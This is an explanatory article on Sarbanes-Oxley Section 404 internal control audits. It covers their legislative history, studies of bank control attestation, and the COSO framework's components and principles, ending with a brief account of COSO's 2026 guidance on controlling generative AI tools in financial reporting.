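# Sarbanes-Oxley internal control audits and the COSO framework

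## What does an internal control audit examine that an ordinary audit does not?

A company whose shares trade on a US stock market must publish annual accounts: a balance sheet, an income statement, a cash flow statement and explanatory notes. Because most people who rely on these accounts cannot check them, the law also requires an independent accounting firm, the outside auditor, to examine them and give a public opinion on whether they present the company's finances fairly. Since 2004, the auditors of many US public companies have had to give a second opinion, on the procedures behind the figures. Accountants call these procedures internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), and the examination that leads to the second opinion is a control audit.

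The requirement comes from Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 already required public companies to have internal controls. Section 404 added that a company's managers must report publicly each year on whether those controls work and that, unless the company is exempt, its auditor must give a separate opinion.

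### What a control is

A control is a step in a company's routine meant to prevent an error or fraud, or to detect it in time to correct it. For example, the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*, a booklet from a policy group affiliated with the American Institute of CPAs, describes a rule that an employee who is allowed to start a payment to a supplier may not also sign the cheque. Because a second person must approve the payment, a thief would need an accomplice, and a mistake about an invoice is less likely to go unnoticed.

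That rule is a preventive control. A detective control finds problems after they happen. For example, if someone compares the company's cash records with the bank's every month, a withdrawal missing from the company's books will show up as a difference that needs explaining.

The two-person rule can fail in design or in operation. The design fails if the second person sees only an amount and a supplier's name, and so cannot tell a false invoice from a real one. Even a well-designed rule fails in operation if the second person is busy and approves whatever arrives. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee auditors, and the board sets the rules for control audits. Its *AS 2201* (2007) classifies either fault as a deficiency, along with a sound procedure carried out by someone who lacks the necessary authority or competence.

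### Two audits of the same payments

Suppose the company made 10,000 payments to suppliers last year. An auditor concerned only with the accounts wants to know whether the expense on the income statement and the unpaid bills on the balance sheet are about right. The auditor might compare a sample of payments with their invoices and the bank statement. If they match, that is good evidence for the figures, and it matters little who approved each payment.

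The control audit examines who approved what. The auditor asks staff how approvals work, watches them approve payments, inspects the records and repeats some of the checks. Even ten thousand correct payments would not show that the approval control works, because one honest and careful clerk could have made them all alone. Under PCAOB rules, the auditor may not infer that a control works because tests of the figures found no errors, and must test the control itself. Errors in the figures do count as evidence against the controls.

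Auditors looked at controls long before 2004, but they did so to plan their own work. According to the PCAOB's *A Layperson’s Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)*, which a board member wrote in 2006, auditors learned enough about the controls to decide how much to check the figures, and checked more where the controls were poor. The guide describes this as a way to "audit around" the flaws. The resulting accounts could be right, but the company had no particular incentive to fix the controls.

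Even at companies exempt from the control audit, the auditor must understand the controls, evaluate the design of those that bear on the audit and confirm that the company has put them in place, according to the Center for Audit Quality. An auditor who finds serious flaws must report them in writing to management and to the directors who oversee the audit. But the auditor does not have to test whether the controls work in practice, and does not publish an opinion on them.

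A control audit also covers controls that an auditor checking only the accounts could skip. For example, an auditor who doubts the stock records can count more of the stock instead of testing the controls over those records. To give an opinion on the controls as a whole, however, the auditor needs evidence about selected controls for every claim in the accounts that could plausibly be materially wrong. The same firm does both audits and gives both reports the same date, and one test can often serve for both.

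### Who has to do what

Section 302 of the U.S. Congress's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every annual and quarterly report. They must state that, to their knowledge, the report is not materially untrue or misleading, and that they are responsible for the internal controls and have recently evaluated them. They must also state that they have told the auditor and the audit committee about serious weaknesses in those controls and about any fraud by people with a significant role in them.

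Section 404(a) applies only to the annual report, in which management must state that it is responsible for establishing and maintaining adequate controls over financial reporting, and must assess whether they were effective at the end of the fiscal year. Section 404(b) requires the auditor to "attest to, and report on, the assessment made by the management", which means gathering evidence on that assessment and then vouching for it or declining to. Congress also specified that this may not be a separate engagement, so a company cannot hire one firm to audit its accounts and another to audit its controls.

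Under the current standard, the auditor gives an opinion on the controls themselves. In the model report, the auditor states that the company "maintained, in all material respects, effective internal control over financial reporting" on a given date. Section 404(b), read literally, might require the auditor to check only how managers made their assessment, and some people did read it that way. Against that reading, the PCAOB guide cites Section 103 of the same Act, which requires the auditor's report to describe the auditor's own testing of the controls, evaluate them and disclose any material weakness. The auditor's opinion is therefore adverse when the controls have failed, even if managers correctly report the failure.

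The work divides as follows:

- **Management** designs and runs the controls and assesses them each year. It may not use the auditor's tests as part of the basis for that assessment.
- **The audit committee**, a group of directors, oversees financial reporting, and hires and supervises the outside auditor.
- **The outside auditor**, a firm independent of the company, tests the controls and publishes an opinion.
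- **The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)**, the federal regulator of public companies, writes the rules that companies follow. It also approves the PCAOB's standards and budget.
- **The PCAOB**, legally a private nonprofit corporation and not a government agency, registers audit firms, sets the standards for their work, inspects them and disciplines them.

### How much "effective" means

A company's internal controls are considered effective only if they have no material weakness, meaning a deficiency, or several together, that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented or caught in time. Under the SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Management’s Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007), managers may not qualify their conclusion by writing that controls are effective except for a particular flaw.

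Much therefore depends on what "material" means. The SEC's staff wrote in the Federal Register (1999) that an item is material when there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable person. The staff accept a percentage cut-off as a first step, but not as a substitute for looking at the circumstances. So a company with billions in revenue can have sloppy controls over petty cash and still pass, as long as nothing about the petty cash would matter to an investor. The auditor applies the same materiality considerations in both audits.

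Controls are also only supposed to give reasonable assurance. US securities law defines this as the level that would satisfy "prudent officials" managing their own affairs, and the SEC accepts that prudent officials may reach different answers. Controls can fail because people make mistakes, two signatories collude, or a chief executive orders staff to ignore a procedure. A control can count as effective even if it does not work every time.

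Controls give the company reasonable assurance about its accounts, and the auditor in turn obtains reasonable assurance about whether those controls have a material weakness. A clean control opinion rests on both levels of assurance, neither of which is a guarantee.

The opinion on the accounts covers a full year of income and cash flows, but the opinion on controls applies only to the last day of the fiscal year. If managers find a material weakness during the year and fix it by year-end, the SEC lets them report that controls were effective, though they should consider whether other rules require them to disclose the repaired weakness. For example, a company that let one clerk pay suppliers alone until August can still receive a clean opinion on its controls if it added a second approver in September. The new step must have run long enough for the auditor to test it, but the auditor need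 not test the old arrangement for the control opinion. The opinion does not cover later periods, and the auditor's report must warn that controls may become inadequate as conditions change.

### Four possible combinations

Since the two opinions answer different questions, they can come apart. The table sets out what may have happened in each case.

| | Controls effective at year-end | Controls ineffective at year-end |
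|---|---|---|
| **Published accounts sound** | Controls stopped or caught any material error, or none arose | No material error happened to arise, or the auditor found it and the company corrected it before publication |
| **Published accounts materially wrong** | Collusion, an override or a rare lapse defeated controls that normally work, and the auditor missed the error too | An error passed through the weak spot, and the auditor's tests also missed it |

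A company can have clean accounts and a material weakness in the same year. This can happen by luck, because the severity of a deficiency depends on the misstatements it could let through, not on whether any occurred.

The other way is through the auditor. Suppose the finance staff do not understand the accounting for a complicated contract, and their draft overstates profit by a large amount. The auditor notices, and the company corrects the figures before publishing them. But under the PCAOB standard, the auditor's work is not part of the company's controls, so those controls failed. According to the PCAOB guide, neither the company nor the auditor has to disclose the correction. Without a control opinion, an outsider would see only the corrected accounts. The weakness in the controls matters most for the quarterly reports, which the company publishes without an audit, so nobody may catch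 the next mistake.

If the auditor finds a material weakness, the opinion on controls must be adverse. The auditor must then determine how the weakness affects the tests of the figures, and disclose whether it affected the opinion on the accounts. An adverse control opinion beside a clean accounts opinion therefore means the auditor found enough other evidence to trust the figures. If that evidence was misleading, the company belongs in the bottom right cell of the table.

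Cases where the accounts are wrong but the controls are effective are harder to observe. An auditor who finds a material error that the company's controls would not have detected must treat it as an indicator of a material weakness, so the auditor is unlikely to report wrong accounts and effective controls at the same time. Such cases usually emerge later through a restatement, which is a company's correction of accounts it has already published.

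A restatement to correct a material error is an indicator of a material weakness, but not proof of one. After a restatement, the SEC asks managers to consider whether their original disclosures have become misleading, but does not require them to reassess their conclusion about controls. A year's accounts may therefore be found wrong while its controls are still recorded as "effective". That alone does not show whether the controls were good but happened to miss the error, or the conclusion was mistaken.

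GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, gives a rough idea of how often companies link restatements to bad controls. GAO drew a random sample of 100 companies that announced restatements in 2022 and 2023. Of these, 67 cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses: 41 of the 56 companies exempt from the auditor's attestation, and 26 of the 44 subject to it. The other 33 did not cite both, which is a large share if one expects wrong accounts and bad controls always to go together. GAO cautions that the sample does not generalize to all public companies, and the count depends on what companies chose to disclose.

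### What the audit leaves out

The COSO framework, which nearly all US companies use to judge their controls, covers efficient operations, reliable reporting and compliance with the law, but Section 404 covers only controls over financial reporting. When the SEC was writing its rules, a few commenters urged it to include risk management and corporate governance as well. The SEC declined, explaining in the Federal Register (2003) that it read Section 404 as being about financial reporting, that many commenters already thought the narrower version expensive, and that auditors had not traditionally tested controls outside financial reporting.

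A footnote to the same release illustrates the limits of ICFR with a warehouse that has a fence and a gatekeeper. These safeguards normally fall outside ICFR because staff periodically count the stock and record any losses, so the accounts stay accurate even if goods are stolen. But if management relies on running records without a count, as it may for a quarterly report, the fence and gatekeeper become part of ICFR, because an undetected theft would make the accounts wrong.

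By that test, a company can have effective ICFR even if it pursues a ruinous strategy, sells a dangerous product or breaks environmental law, as long as its accounts properly reflect the financial consequences. ICFR covers legal compliance only where a law directly concerns how the financial statements are prepared.

The control audit also leaves out much of the annual report. It covers the financial statements and their notes, but not the section in which managers discuss the year's results. Managers must maintain a wider set of "disclosure controls" for everything else a company must report to the SEC. The SEC rule now in force, the eCFR's *§ 240.13a-15 Controls and procedures*, requires managers of US companies to evaluate these controls every quarter, but Section 404(b) does not require an auditor to attest to the result.

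## Why did Congress require control audits in 2002?

Congress wrote Section 404 in a few months, but the idea was more than twenty years old. The SEC had proposed audited public reports on controls in 1979 and then dropped the plan. In 1991, Congress required similar reports from large banks. By 2002, lawmakers had a fair amount of experience to draw on, but much less evidence about whether such reports made accounts more reliable.

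### A bribery law with accounting rules in it

In the mid-1970s, investigations that grew out of Watergate showed that many large American companies had been paying foreign officials to win business. By 1977, more than 400 companies had admitted to questionable or illegal payments totaling over $300 million, according to that year's House committee report on the bill against such payments. Companies had hidden many of the payments by keeping cash off the books or by recording bribes as something else, such as commissions.

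The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 therefore made it a crime to bribe foreign officials and gave public companies two accounting duties, which apply even to a company that never does business abroad. Companies must keep accurate books and records. They must also maintain internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that nobody uses the company's assets without authority, that transactions follow management's instructions, and that the records are good enough to prepare proper accounts from. Williams (1980), then chairman of the SEC, called this the only part of federal securities law that dealt directly with companies' internal practices rather than with disclosure or trading, in *Opening Statement of the Honorable Harold M. Williams*.

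The 1977 Act did not require anyone to tell investors whether the controls worked. Williams observed that the adequacy of a company's controls would usually become a legal question only after they had failed.

### The SEC tries twice

In April 1979 the SEC proposed a rule that would have required managers to state each year whether their controls gave the assurance that the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 demanded. An independent accountant would have examined the statement and reported on it. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act imposed broadly similar requirements 23 years later.

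Companies objected to the cost of the accountant's work and to the legal risk of reporting flaws. The control duty in the 1977 Act has no materiality threshold, so a manager who reported any flaw might be admitting a violation. Some critics suspected that the SEC wanted the reports as evidence for prosecutions, and asked whether the rule would breach the constitutional protection against self-incrimination. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 1980. Its staff had advised leaving the matter to companies and accountants, who were already developing voluntary reports, and reviewing it in three years.

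Seven years later, the Treadway Commission's *Report of the National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (1987) concluded that voluntary reporting had failed. The commission was a private body sponsored by five accounting organizations and chaired by a former SEC commissioner, James Treadway. Many companies still published no report on their controls, and the commission wanted the SEC to require one. It proposed limiting the required reports to material matters to meet the objections of 1979.

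The commission did not recommend control audits or any other increase in the work auditors had to do on controls. It asked only that the standard audit report describe how far the auditor had reviewed them, since this varied from one audit to the next. It had also found that most cases of fraudulent reporting involved top management, who were best placed to override controls, so many of its recommendations concerned the example set by executives and the vigilance of audit committees. Having an audit committee did not always prevent fraud, however. Of the companies in the SEC's fraud cases from 1981 to 1986, 69% had one, compared with 85% of all public companies.

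In 1988 the SEC proposed a rule requiring managers to assess their controls. The auditor would only have to read the assessment and object if it contradicted what the audit had found. *The Treadway Commission Report* (Grundfest and Berueffy, 1989), an outline by an SEC commissioner and his counsel, explains that the SEC thought this would cost little because new auditing standards already required auditors to understand a client's controls and report serious flaws to its directors.

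Even so, the SEC never adopted the rule. Akers (1991), in *SEC Proposed Rules on Report of Management Responsibilities*, analyzed the 115 comment letters and found general support for the basic idea. About 40% of the respondents already published a report on their controls. But about 80% of those who addressed the assessment of effectiveness opposed making it compulsory, mainly because the SEC had given no criteria for judging a control system. Companies could therefore mean different things by "effective", and readers could not tell which standard a company had used. The Treadway Commission had asked its sponsors to develop common criteria, and they published the COSO framework in 1992.

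### The bank law of 1991

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 (FDICIA) did, however, require the managers of larger banks to assess their ICFR every year and an independent accountant to attest to the assessment. About 1,150 banks had failed in the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, and because the government insures deposits, it had a direct interest in finding trouble early. Congress let the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, decide which banks were large enough to be covered, as long as it exempted every bank with assets below $150 million.

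The FDIC began in 1993 with a much higher threshold, $500 million, and has raised it twice. The figures below come from *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds*, the FDIC rule that made the second increase.

| | Assets at which attestation applies | Institutions covered | Share of industry assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | $500 million | About 1,000 of 14,000 | 75% |
| 2005, before the increase | $500 million | More than 1,150 of 8,900 | About 90% |
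| 2005, after the increase | $1 billion | About 600 | About 86% |
| From January 2026 | $5 billion | About 7% | About 89% |

The 2026 change released more than 700 banks from the control requirements. The FDIC argued that inflation and mergers had brought in banks the rule was never meant to cover, and that a $5 billion threshold roughly restored the original coverage. Some commenters objected that the financial data small banks file with regulators would become less reliable, particularly because the FDIC also raised the threshold for an ordinary audit from $500 million to $1 billion. The thresholds will now rise automatically with inflation. A bank that is also a public company must still comply with Section 404, even if it falls below the FDIC's thresholds.

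Bank attestation was less demanding than the control audit that followed it. According to an adviser quoted by BankersOnline, a trade website, the auditor assessed only management's assertions under the bank law, but must also evaluate the controls themselves under Sarbanes-Oxley. Banks could also choose whether to disclose the deficiencies they found.

### Did it improve banks' accounts?

The law covered banks above the threshold and exempted those below it, which gave researchers a natural comparison. In *How Does Internal Control Regulation Affect Financial Reporting?*, Altamuro and Beatty (2009) compared the two groups over the seven years before the law and the seven after. They looked closely at the loan-loss provision, the amount a bank charges against profit for loans it expects to go bad. Because the provision is an estimate, managers can pad it in good years and draw on the padding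 in poor ones.

After the law, covered banks' loan-loss provisions tracked actual loan losses more closely than before, relative to those of exempt banks. Their profits became a better guide to future profits and cash flows, and they adjusted their results less to show growth. These gains were larger in the first three quarters of the year than in the fourth, when more auditors are present and can catch errors themselves, as one would expect if better controls were responsible. Covered banks' accounts also became less conservative, with a smaller cushion against bad news. Altamuro and Beatty accept that whether reporting improved depends on how one defines quality.

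LaFond and You (2010), in *The federal deposit insurance corporation improvement act, bank internal controls*, doubted that the control rules had caused the improvements. The 1991 law also raised capital requirements and changed how banks paid for deposit insurance, and regulators may have enforced the whole law more strictly at banks they considered too big to fail. According to a summary by HKUST (2010), a Hong Kong university, LaFond and You re-ran two of the tests and again found that covered banks had improved on loan-loss provisions. The result for the persistence of profits looked odd, because covered banks had not changed and exempt banks had got worse.

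The method subtracts the change at exempt banks from the change at covered ones, so if covered banks stay level and exempt banks decline, it counts the whole decline as a benefit of the law. This is reasonable if covered banks would have declined too without the law, but misleading if small banks were declining for some other reason.

*Impact of FDICIA internal controls on bank risk taking* (Jin, Kanagaretnam and colleagues, 2013) studied 1,138 banks and found that those under the control rules took fewer risks before the 2007–2009 financial crisis and were less likely to fail during it.

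When the threshold rose in 2005, banks with assets between $500 million and $1 billion no longer needed attestation. Gopalan, Imdieke and colleagues (2020) studied the effects in *Reliance on External Assurance in Bank Monitoring*, using confidential supervisory records. These banks reported about 3% more loans on which they had stopped counting interest as income, a classification that involves judgment. Loans that were only overdue, which banks identify by counting days, did not increase. Government examiners also gave these banks lower ratings and spent about ten days longer on their targeted examinations, which often concern controls.

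Gopalan and colleagues conclude that the examiners had been relying on the auditors and became stricter once they could not. If so, some of the deterioration that earlier studies blamed on the loss of the audit was due to tougher supervision. In the published version of the study, as summarized in Mays Business School's *Bank Regulation in the Absence of External Auditors*, the exempted banks' loan-loss provisions became timelier and their reserves seem to have improved. Altamuro and Beatty, however, found that provisions improved when attestation was introduced. These findings can both be true if provisions improve when a competent outsider, whether an auditor or an examiner, examines the loans closely.

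Dahl and Jenson (2016), in *The Reach and Effectiveness of FDICIA*, examined whether a bank's published accounts gave warning of a downgrade by its supervisors. In 45,633 yearly observations from 2005 to 2015, accounts audited under FDICIA's rules on controls and audit committees gave better warning than accounts audited without such rules, though not in every period. The benefit was less clear for banks subject only to the Sarbanes-Oxley version of the rules.

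On balance, the bank evidence modestly favors control attestation. The finding on loan-loss provisions held up in a hostile re-test, and it concerns a figure over which bank managers have a great deal of discretion. But every bank in these studies also had government examiners, which ordinary public companies don't have. The studies also came too late to inform the Act. Altamuro and Beatty's paper appeared seven years after Congress voted.

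### Enron, WorldCom and the bill

Enron, an energy trading company, collapsed in December 2001. It had used partnerships, some run by its chief financial officer, to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Its board knew of the conflict of interest and had ordered senior executives to review each deal with those partnerships. An inquiry for the board, led by the law school dean William Powers, reported in February 2002 that these controls were inadequate and that the executives had not carried them out properly.

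The Senate Banking Committee, under Paul Sarbanes, held ten hearings in February and March 2002. Most of the resulting bill dealt with auditors. It created the PCAOB and restricted the consulting work that audit firms could sell to companies they audited. Section 404 was a small part of the bill. The committee's accompanying report, *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002* (2002), explains the section in two paragraphs and a quotation.

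The quotation is from Charles Bowsher, who had run the GAO and later chaired the accounting profession's own oversight board. He wanted the chief executive and chief financial officer to sign a yearly statement on controls and the auditor to review it. He reminded the senators that the GAO had concluded in 1996 that such a review would help auditors give more useful assurance. The accounting profession had supported the idea, he said, but the SEC had not acted. The committee added that banks had faced a similar requirement since 1991.

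The Senate Banking Committee approved the bill by 17 votes to 4 on June 18, 2002. A week later WorldCom, a telephone company, announced that it had overstated its cash flow by $3.8 billion. It had recorded fees paid to other networks, an ordinary running cost, as if they were long-term investments, which moved the expense into future years. Section 404 was already in the bill by then, although WorldCom is often given as a reason for it. The scandal ended nearly all opposition to the bill. The Senate passed the final text 99 to 0 and the House 423 to 3, and President George W. Bush signed it on July 30.

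The Treadway Commission's findings give reason to doubt that a control audit would have stopped the fraud at Enron or WorldCom, since senior executives were behind both. But Enron's executives had neglected reviews that the board required, and WorldCom's internal auditors uncovered the fraud there by finding large transfers with no supporting documents. An outsider testing whether controls operated as designed might have noticed either problem. Nobody had shown this by 2002, and the committee's explanation of Section 404 does not discuss it.

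The senators knew the requirement was workable. Many companies already published reports on their controls, the COSO framework had addressed the main complaint of 1988, and banks holding most of the industry's assets had been obtaining attestations for nine years. The committee assumed that these attestations had made banks' accounts more reliable and that the results would carry over to companies that, unlike banks, had no examiners, but it cited no evidence for either assumption.

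Congress also assumed that control audits would be cheap. The Senate Banking Committee wrote that it did not intend the auditor's evaluation to be "the basis for increased charges or fees", because good audits already included extensive testing of controls. Some did, but where auditors had been working around poor controls, most of the control testing would be new work. The Act banned a separate engagement for the evaluation, but the statement about fees appeared only in the committee's report, which was not binding. The SEC's 2003 cost forecast also proved far too low.

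## What standard are the controls judged against?

To give an opinion on a company's accounts, an auditor compares them with generally accepted accounting principles, the US accounting rules. An opinion on controls also needs a standard, because without one, two auditors who disagreed about a procedure would have no way to settle the matter. This was the main objection to the SEC's 1988 proposal.

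When the SEC drafted its rules for Section 404 in 2002, it nearly left managers once again without criteria for judging their controls. It took its definition of internal control from an auditing standard, and 14 of the 25 commenters on that definition opposed it, according to the SEC's final rule release, *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003). Several objected that the standard only helped auditors plan their work on the accounts and gave managers no way to tell whether controls were effective. Every commenter who answered the SEC's question about evaluation criteria wanted some.

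### The SEC's tests for a framework

The final rules require managers to judge their controls against a suitable and recognized framework. The body that wrote it must have followed due process, which includes circulating the framework widely for public comment. To be suitable, a framework must:

- be free from bias
- permit reasonably consistent measurements of a company's controls, both qualitative and quantitative
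- be complete enough that it omits nothing that would change the conclusion
- be relevant to ICFR

Managers must name their chosen framework in the annual report, and the auditor must use the same one.

Completeness and consistency are in some tension. A framework that covers everything relevant at a bank, a drug company and a small software firm has to be fairly general, and a more general framework leaves more room for two people to apply it differently.

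### How COSO became the default

COSO is a committee of the five US associations that sponsored the Treadway Commission. They represent accounting academics, certified public accountants, financial executives, internal auditors and management accountants. The accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand drafted the 1992 framework and its successor, PwC, wrote the 2013 revision, so auditors apply criteria that an audit firm wrote. *COSO ― Is "it" fit for purpose?*, a critical chapter from about 2006, argues that COSO's work fails the SEC's first test because people with an auditing background dominated it.

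The framework went through public comment. COSO's draft of March 1991 had nine components, and the final version had five. COSO dropped objective setting, for example, because some respondents considered it part of management rather than control. The chapter attributes the changes to lobbying by traditionally minded auditors. Public comment satisfies the due-process test, but it also gives well-organized groups a chance to reshape a framework.

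Few companies relied on the COSO framework at first. The chapter reports a survey by Parveen Gupta, an accounting professor, in which 38% of 373 respondents said their company had not used the framework at all before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and only 11% said it had been used to a large extent.

In 2003, the SEC said that COSO's framework met its criteria. It did not require companies to use the framework, because suitable alternatives existed abroad and others might appear in the United States. Its examples were the *Guidance on Assessing Control* from Canada's Institute of Chartered Accountants, part of a series usually called CoCo, and the Turnbull Report from the equivalent institute in England and Wales. The law firm Perkins Coie concluded that COSO might still be the only realistic choice for US companies. FindLaw's *Securities and Exchange Commission Requires Internal Control Report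 for Annual Reports* noted that banks supervised by the FDIC were already using COSO.

The PCAOB strengthened COSO's position in 2004 by basing AS 2, its first standard for control audits, on the framework. The standard, reproduced in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule on Auditing Standard No. 2* (2004), allows other frameworks, but they should cover all of COSO's general themes. A company that chose a different framework would have an auditor whose instructions were based on COSO. In a January 2006 poll by the magazine CFO, 82% of respondents said they used COSO.

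In 2005 the Institute of Management Accountants, one of COSO's own sponsors, planned a conference to preview a rival framework it had designed for managers rather than auditors. Attendees began pulling out. One person told CFO that regulators had refused to come because they did not want to seem to endorse a competitor. The institute cancelled the conference and agreed to develop its method within the COSO framework.

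The foreign alternatives differ from COSO in both length and purpose. COSO's 1992 manual ran to 353 pages, of which 203 were evaluation tools outside the framework itself. A draft revision of the Turnbull guidance covered all internal controls in about 11 pages, according to The CFO, a finance website. The Financial Reporting Council's *Review of the Turnbull Guidance on Internal Control* (2005) found evidence, including a survey of directors, that the guidance had helped British companies manage risk. But helping directors manage risk is easier than supporting a public conclusion about whether controls are effective. Some foreign frameworks do not require managers to reach such a conclusion, but the SEC requires foreign companies that use them to state one anyway.

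### Three objectives, five components, seventeen principles

COSO's *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013) defines internal control as a process that directors, managers and staff carry out to gain reasonable assurance about three kinds of objective. Operations objectives concern how well the organization works, including how it protects its assets. Reporting objectives concern the reliability of its reports, and compliance objectives concern obeying the law. A control audit deals mainly with reporting objectives for the published accounts.

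For each kind of objective, an organization needs five components of control. COSO divides these into 17 principles, shortened here:

| Component | What it involves | Principles |
|---|---|---|
| **Control environment** | The standards, oversight and incentives that shape how people behave | 1. Commitment to integrity and ethical values<br>2. Independent oversight by the board<br>3. Clear structure, authority and responsibility<br>4. Competent people<br>5. Accountability for control duties |
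| **Risk assessment** | Working out what could go wrong | 6. Clear objectives<br>7. Identifying and analyzing risks<br>8. Considering possible fraud<br>9. Assessing significant changes |
| **Control activities** | The checks themselves, such as approvals and reconciliations | 10. Controls that reduce risks to an acceptable level<br>11. General controls over technology<br>12. Policies and procedures that put controls into practice |
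| **Information and communication** | Getting the right facts to the right people | 13. Relevant, good-quality information<br>14. Communication inside the organization<br>15. Communication with outsiders |
| **Monitoring activities** | Checking that the whole system still works | 16. Ongoing or separate evaluations<br>17. Prompt reporting of deficiencies to those who can fix them |

The rule that two people must approve a supplier payment is a control activity, but it depends on the other four components. Someone has to recognize that false invoices are a risk. The second approver needs to see the invoice, not just the amount. Someone must check periodically that approvals still happen. The rule also does little if a senior manager can bully the approver into signing.

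### What it takes to pass

Controls are effective under the framework only if every relevant principle is "present and functioning". A principle is "present" if it is part of the system's design, and "functioning" if it continues to exist in practice. The five components must also be "operating together" to reduce the risk of missing an objective to an acceptable level. For example, a company that reviews its controls and assesses its risks every year could still fall short if the reviewers' findings never reached the people assessing the risks.

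COSO uses the term "major deficiency" for a failure serious enough to make the system ineffective. Under COSO, a company cannot make up for a major deficiency in one principle by doing well on another. Deloitte's *Challenges and leading practices related to implementing COSO's "Internal Control — Integrated Framework"* treats a principle that is not present and functioning as a material weakness.

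A company does not have to apply each principle as well as possible, and managers may weigh the cost of a control against its benefit. Before deciding that a principle has failed, they may also count controls listed under other principles. If the company's fraud assessment (Principle 8) looks weak, for instance, they can consider whether clear lines of authority (Principle 3) and accountability (Principle 5) help to satisfy that principle. COSO describes typical features of each principle, called points of focus, but managers need not assess these separately and may replace any that do not suit the company.

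COSO gives a worked example of a company whose internal control fails. The company offers no formal training on its standards of conduct, has no process for evaluating staff against them, and handles breaches case by case. Its managers decide that together these flaws are a major deficiency, so Principle 1 fails. Principle 5 also fails, because senior managers' large bonuses depend on sales and nobody has considered the pressure this creates. The board doesn't document its reviews of risk assessments, but the managers judge this less serious and pass Principle 2. Because two principles fail, the control environment fails, and so does the whole system, even if every supplier payment has two genuine approvals.

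### Evidence of integrity, and evidence about software

An auditor can't inspect a company's integrity directly, but for Principle 1 can look for the procedures and records that a company would have if it took honesty seriously. A code of conduct signed by staff helps show that the principle is present. To show that it is functioning, the company might produce training records, a log of calls to its ethics hotline, and files showing that an independent person investigated each allegation. COSO also expects managers to consider leaders' integrity when deciding on pay and promotion.

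Disciplinary records may be the most revealing evidence of a company's ethical climate. COSO wants companies to hold employees to the same standards and to deal with breaches consistently. If a company dismissed a clerk for a false expense claim but only warned its best salesperson for a similar one, its code would have little force. Still, an auditor can show that the climate is bad more easily than that it is good, because a company whose chief executive intends to falsify the accounts can still have complete training records and a well-run hotline.

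Principle 11 concerns the general controls that keep a company's software reliable. COSO's example is a program that compares newly entered data with existing records and rejects anything that does not match. If a company's software blocks a supplier payment unless the invoice matches an order, the auditor needs evidence that the program worked when the company installed it, that only suitable people can alter it or its data, and that the company approves and tests any changes.

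Most of this evidence is easy to check. The company can show its original test results, its periodic reviews of who has access, and the approval for each change to the program. An auditor can compare a list of employees who left during the year with a list of active accounts, and any name on both lists is an exception. Two competent auditors should find the same names, but they might disagree about how much the exceptions matter, since that depends on what each account could do and whether anyone used it.

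### Revising and extending the framework

The 2013 revision kept the definition of internal control and the five components. It mainly added an explicit statement of the 17 principles, which were only implicit in the 1992 text, and a requirement that each relevant principle be present and functioning. It also widened the reporting objective to include internal and non-financial reports, which made little difference to Section 404. COSO treated the 1992 edition as superseded after December 15, 2014.

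Stating the principles separately made some omissions harder to overlook. *COSO ― Is "it" fit for purpose?* describes a 2006 study by the Institute of Management Accountants in which more than a quarter of respondents had made no formal assessment of fraud controls. Under the revised framework, fraud has its own principle. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Present and functioning* (2014) suggests what a company might consider under that principle, such as bias in complex accounting estimates, or managers overriding controls to push extra stock onto distributors and inflate revenue.

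The same study found that more than 60% of respondents did not use COSO to assess their technology controls. About half used COBIT, a framework written for that purpose. COSO expanded its discussion of technology in 2013 but did not cover particular current technologies in detail, although some respondents had asked it to. It has mostly dealt with new technology through separate guidance.

In February 2026, COSO published guidance for generative AI. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett et al., 2026) keeps all 17 principles and explains how to apply them to eight types of use, such as extracting data, processing transactions and making forecasts. Under Principle 1, for example, a company should have an acceptable-use policy that lists the data that staff must not enter. Under Principle 3, each AI tool should have a named owner responsible for its risks and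 controls.

Earlier COSO guidance on automation dealt with software that follows fixed rules. An ordinary invoice-matching program treats the same invoice the same way until someone changes the program or its data. A generative model may treat the same invoice differently each time, and a vendor update can change its behavior without anyone at the company touching it. Emett therefore recommends treating the model's outputs as claims that need checking, managing prompts as strictly as other system settings, and moving toward continuous monitoring. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* adds that companies should log the model version, prompts and approvals, and track how often staff override the system.

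Deloitte advises companies not to treat COSO's guidance on generative AI as a rulebook. COSO said in 2013 that none of its other guidance, past or future, would take precedence over the framework, so a company can presumably depart from the AI recommendations if it satisfies the framework's principles another way. COSO has also issued new documents on corporate governance and enterprise risk management, according to RSM's *COSO issues guidance on GenAI, governance and decision confidence* (2026).

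### Are the principles too broad to audit?

Critics have mostly argued that the framework fails the SEC's test of consistent measurement. *COSO ― Is "it" fit for purpose?* argues that a framework passes this test only if several teams, given the same facts, would reach reasonably similar conclusions. The chapter contrasts COSO's framework, which has no weights or scores, with the Baldrige framework for quality management, which rates an organization out of 1,000 points. Tim Leech, a consultant, told *CFO* that COSO was like a book of grammar principles, which does not help a teacher decide whether a fourth-grader's essay should pass.

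Leech had a stake in the matter, having worked since 1986 on the method that the Institute of Management Accountants was promoting. Leech also objected to the draft of the 2013 revision, arguing in Treasury & Risk's *Building a Better ERM* (2012) that thousands of control failures had occurred at companies that auditors had certified as sound. That is weaker evidence against COSO than it looks, because auditors can also reach the wrong answer by applying good criteria badly.

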